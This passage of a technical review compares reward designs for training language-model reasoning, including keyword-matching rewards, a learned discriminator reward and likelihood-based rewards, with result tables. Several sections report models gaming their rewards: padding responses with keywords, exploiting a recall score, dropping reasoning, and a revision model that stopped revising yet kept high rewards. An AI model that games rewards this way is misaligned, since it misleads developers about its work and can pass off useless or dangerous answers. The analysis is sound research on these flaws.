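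The full training procedure raised the average score of three sizes of Qwen3-VL across four tests by 3.6 to 4.4 points. Besides the step score, the procedure included fine-tuning on 5,000 worked examples, practice in judging solutions, and practice in finding a planted error. In the published ablations, on the middle-sized model, removing the judging practice lowered the score by 0.9 points and removing the planted errors lowered it by 1.4. None of the ablations removed the step score, so its contribution is unknown.

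### Key content in order

Open-ended writing rarely has intermediate results to match. In a method called RLVRR, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, have GPT-4o-mini list the key points of a reference response and pick out short keywords for each. The keywords make up about 15 per cent of the reference. During training, a program finds these keywords in the policy's response, keeping their order and any repeats, and calculates for each key point

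score = longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

For each key point, the content reward takes the best match among three references, then averages these scores over all key points. GPT-4o-mini also writes small programs that check style, such as length and layout, and the total reward is the average of content and style. The method scores the response, so it applies to a reasoning trace only when the trace is part of the response.

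Suppose a reference on storing cooked rice explains that some bacterial spores survive cooking and can produce a toxin, so people should refrigerate leftovers. The keywords are "spores", "toxin" and "refrigerate". A response that goes through all three keywords four times has a keyword list of 12 and a common subsequence of 3 with the reference, so the repetition lowers its score to 0.25. But "Cooking destroys the spores, so no toxin can form and you need not refrigerate leftovers" scores 1.00, even though it gives dangerous advice.

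The table shows how Qwen2.5-3B did on average across five tests of open-ended responses.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 26.7 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 |
| Style reward only | 18.1 |
| Style and share of keywords present | 17.8 |
| Style and randomly chosen words, in order | 27.0 |
| Style and keywords, in order | 31.1 |

When the team rewarded the share of keywords present, the model padded its responses to include more of them, and the benefit of the content reward disappeared. Jiang, Wang and colleagues attribute this both to the padding and to the reward ignoring keyword order. However, the run removed two protections at once, because a simple share neither checks order nor penalizes a long list. Wang and colleagues' critique-writing models exploited a recall score in the same way.

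Words that the program chose at random from the reference, after removing common words such as "the", provided 8.9 of the 13 points that the content reward added to the style reward. About two thirds of the benefit therefore didn't depend on finding the key ideas, although random words from a good response are often relevant too.

On mathematics, rewarding correct answers raised the same model's average over six tests from 46.1 to 51.9 per cent. The new reward raised it to 51.1 per cent when used on the same problems, and to 49.8 per cent when used only on open-ended prompts. Training on the open-ended prompts alone thus produced about three quarters of the new reward's gain from the mathematics problems, so most of that gain need not have come from the mathematical content of the references.

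### Learning to recognise expert reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, don't use a fixed formula to compare texts. They train a second language model, the discriminator, alongside the policy. It reads expert solutions to GSM8K problems and the policy's own traces, and estimates the probability D that the text comes from the expert. Each token then receives

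reward = log D − log(1 − D)

The best possible discriminator outputs D = p_E / (p_E + p_θ), where p_E and p_θ are the probabilities that the expert and the policy would write a given text. The reward then becomes log(p_E / p_θ). A phrase that the expert writes eight times as often as the policy gets a reward of log 8, or about 2.08, whether it is an essential calculation or a habit of style. A phrase that both write equally often gets 0. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a false step scores low only if the expert is less likely than the policy to write it.

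However, a loophole in this reward is less likely to last for a whole training run than one in a fixed formula, because the discriminator keeps learning. Once the policy has picked up one of the expert's habits, that habit stops earning a reward.

Fanconi and colleagues also gave the discriminator damaged traces, labelled as non-expert, so that it would detect errors. They reversed the signs of operations, altered numbers, or swapped the final answer with an intermediate result. Without these examples, a Llama policy's accuracy fell from 49 to 31 per cent. Comparing expert traces with the policy's was evidently not enough, so the team had to specify some kinds of error by hand.

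Fanconi and colleagues conclude that the reward favours correctness over surface form, based on correlations between the reward, averaged over the answer tokens, and several properties of the response. The table gives these correlations for the version of the reward that discounts later tokens, along with accuracy after three kinds of training.

| Policy | Correlation with correct answer | Correlation with whole-number answer | Accuracy, learned reward (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, outcome reward (%) |
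|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 51 | 54 | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.39 | 32 | 55 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.10 | 71 | 67 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 49 | 55 | 73 |

The claim holds for the two larger policies. For the two smaller ones, the reward correlates at least as strongly with whether the answer is a whole number as with whether it is correct. With Llama-3.2-3B, the reward's correlations with correctness and with strict adherence to the required layout are both 0.38. Correct answers to these problems are normally whole numbers, so the first two properties overlap, but the correlations don't show that the discriminator recognises more than the form of a correct answer. They also don't test the reasoning, since "correct" refers only to the final answer. The team prints traces in which the reward drops at the first mistake, but doesn't measure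 how often this happens.

The outcome reward gave the best accuracy with all four policies, and the learned reward did better than fine-tuning with only one of them. A developer who can check answers would therefore have little reason to train with the learned reward alone. Fanconi and colleagues also used the learned reward to choose among several responses, which helped with the Llama models but made no significant difference with the Qwen models.

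### Scoring the answer that a trace leads to

Another group of rewards doesn't compare traces at all. *GeneralThinker* (2026) describes the procedure. The policy writes a trace and an answer. A program replaces the answer with the reference answer and feeds the text back to the model, which gives the probability of each token in the reference answer. The reward is the sum of the logarithms:

reward = Σ log p(answer token | question, trace, earlier answer tokens)

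In the coat problem, the model might give "100" a probability of 0.9 after a valid trace and 0.02 after the trace that adds 20 per cent back and gets 96. The rewards would be −0.11 and −3.91. Wording and route don't matter as long as they lead to the right answer, so the different route in the pens problem could score as well as a copy of the reference.

Some methods use the probability itself instead of its logarithm. If a trace gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, a policy that samples an answer after that trace will be right nine times out of ten, so an outcome reward would average 0.9. The probability reward is therefore an outcome reward without the randomness of sampling an answer, and like an outcome reward, it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. The trace "20 per cent off means £20 off, and 80 + 20 = 100" gets percentages wrong, but it makes "100" almost certain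 and so receives nearly the maximum reward. So does a trace that consists of "The answer must be 100". If the reference answer is wrong, the reward favours reasoning that leads to that wrong answer.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) tries to detect such shortcuts. It trains one model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them, and penalizes the rewriter if a rewritten question makes the answer much more predictable, because the rewrite has probably given the answer away. A reward for reasoning traces can't use that penalty, because good reasoning also makes the answer more predictable.

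If a reference answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to guide training. Its logarithm is about −45, which is usable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several likelihood-based rewards on Qwen and Llama models. On mathematics with short answers, all of them did about as well as an outcome reward or slightly better. On proofs and general instructions, only the rewards that used logarithms still worked, and they only matched fine-tuning on the reference answers without any reasoning.

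In those longer tasks, the models almost stopped reasoning. Traces shortened at first in every task, then recovered on mathematics but not on the long answers. Rewarding length or penalizing changes from the original model kept the traces longer but made results worse. One likely reason for the short traces is that the update has two parts. The first makes useful traces more likely. The second trains the model directly on the reference answer, as fine-tuning does, so the model can improve its score while writing hardly any reasoning.

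Xu and colleagues, whose models also stopped reasoning under a plain likelihood reward, give more weight to the answer tokens that depend on the trace. In a 2026 revision of their paper, the reward for rollout i is

r_i = Σ_j w_j × clip(p_ij), with w_j = exp(ωσ_j) / Σ_k exp(ωσ_k)

Here p_ij is the probability of answer token j after trace i, and σ_j is the standard deviation of that probability across the group's traces. The constant ω, between 1 and 2 in the experiments, controls how strongly the weights differ. Clipping removes the variation in probability for tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible regardless of the trace.

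In one example from Xu and colleagues, the model has to revise a paragraph of a paper after a section has been moved. One trace works out the necessary change, and another gives up. A plain sum of log-probabilities ranks the second trace higher, mainly because the first makes a single token, the number "2", less likely. The weighted reward gives more weight to three tokens that depend on the reasoning, which reverses the ranking. Xu and colleagues estimate that usually only 2 or 3 per cent of the tokens in a long answer depend on the trace in this way. If the noise in the other tokens is independent, a single informative token's effect on the advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of tokens in the answer.

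The table shows results on three of the four tasks. The first column gives the percentage of comparisons won against the untrained model, the second an F1 score averaged over three categories, and the third accuracy.

| Reward | Revising paragraphs | Reviewing contracts | Financial calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 40.8 | 73.4 | – |
| Correct answer | – | – | 69.0 |
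| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Weighted probability | 57.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Weighted probability with rubric check | 61.6 | 80.8 | – |
| Weighted probability with all filters | 63.7 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

Average probability did better than average log-probability on all four tasks, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues found logarithms more reliable. Multiplying token probabilities makes the probability of a whole answer too small to be useful, and averaging them avoids this. Logarithms exaggerate changes in very unlikely tokens. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the logarithm by 2.3, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it by only 0.22. The two teams also measured success differently. Kwiatkowski and colleagues judged long answers partly by the log-probability of the reference, which their preferred reward increases.

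Even the weighted reward left a serious loophole, because it does not depend on the answer the policy writes. In one run on paragraph revision, the model stopped making revisions and still received high rewards. Xu and colleagues responded with a rubric check that gates whole groups of rollouts. An unchanged copy of the starting model writes up to ten yes-or-no requirements for each task, based on the reference answer, and judges the rollouts against them. The check discards a group unless at least one rollout meets each requirement and every rollout in the top quarter by reward meets at least 60 per cent of them. This raised the win rate on revisions from 57.8 to 61.6 per cent. The requirements apply only to the final text, so a group can pass even if its reasoning is poor.
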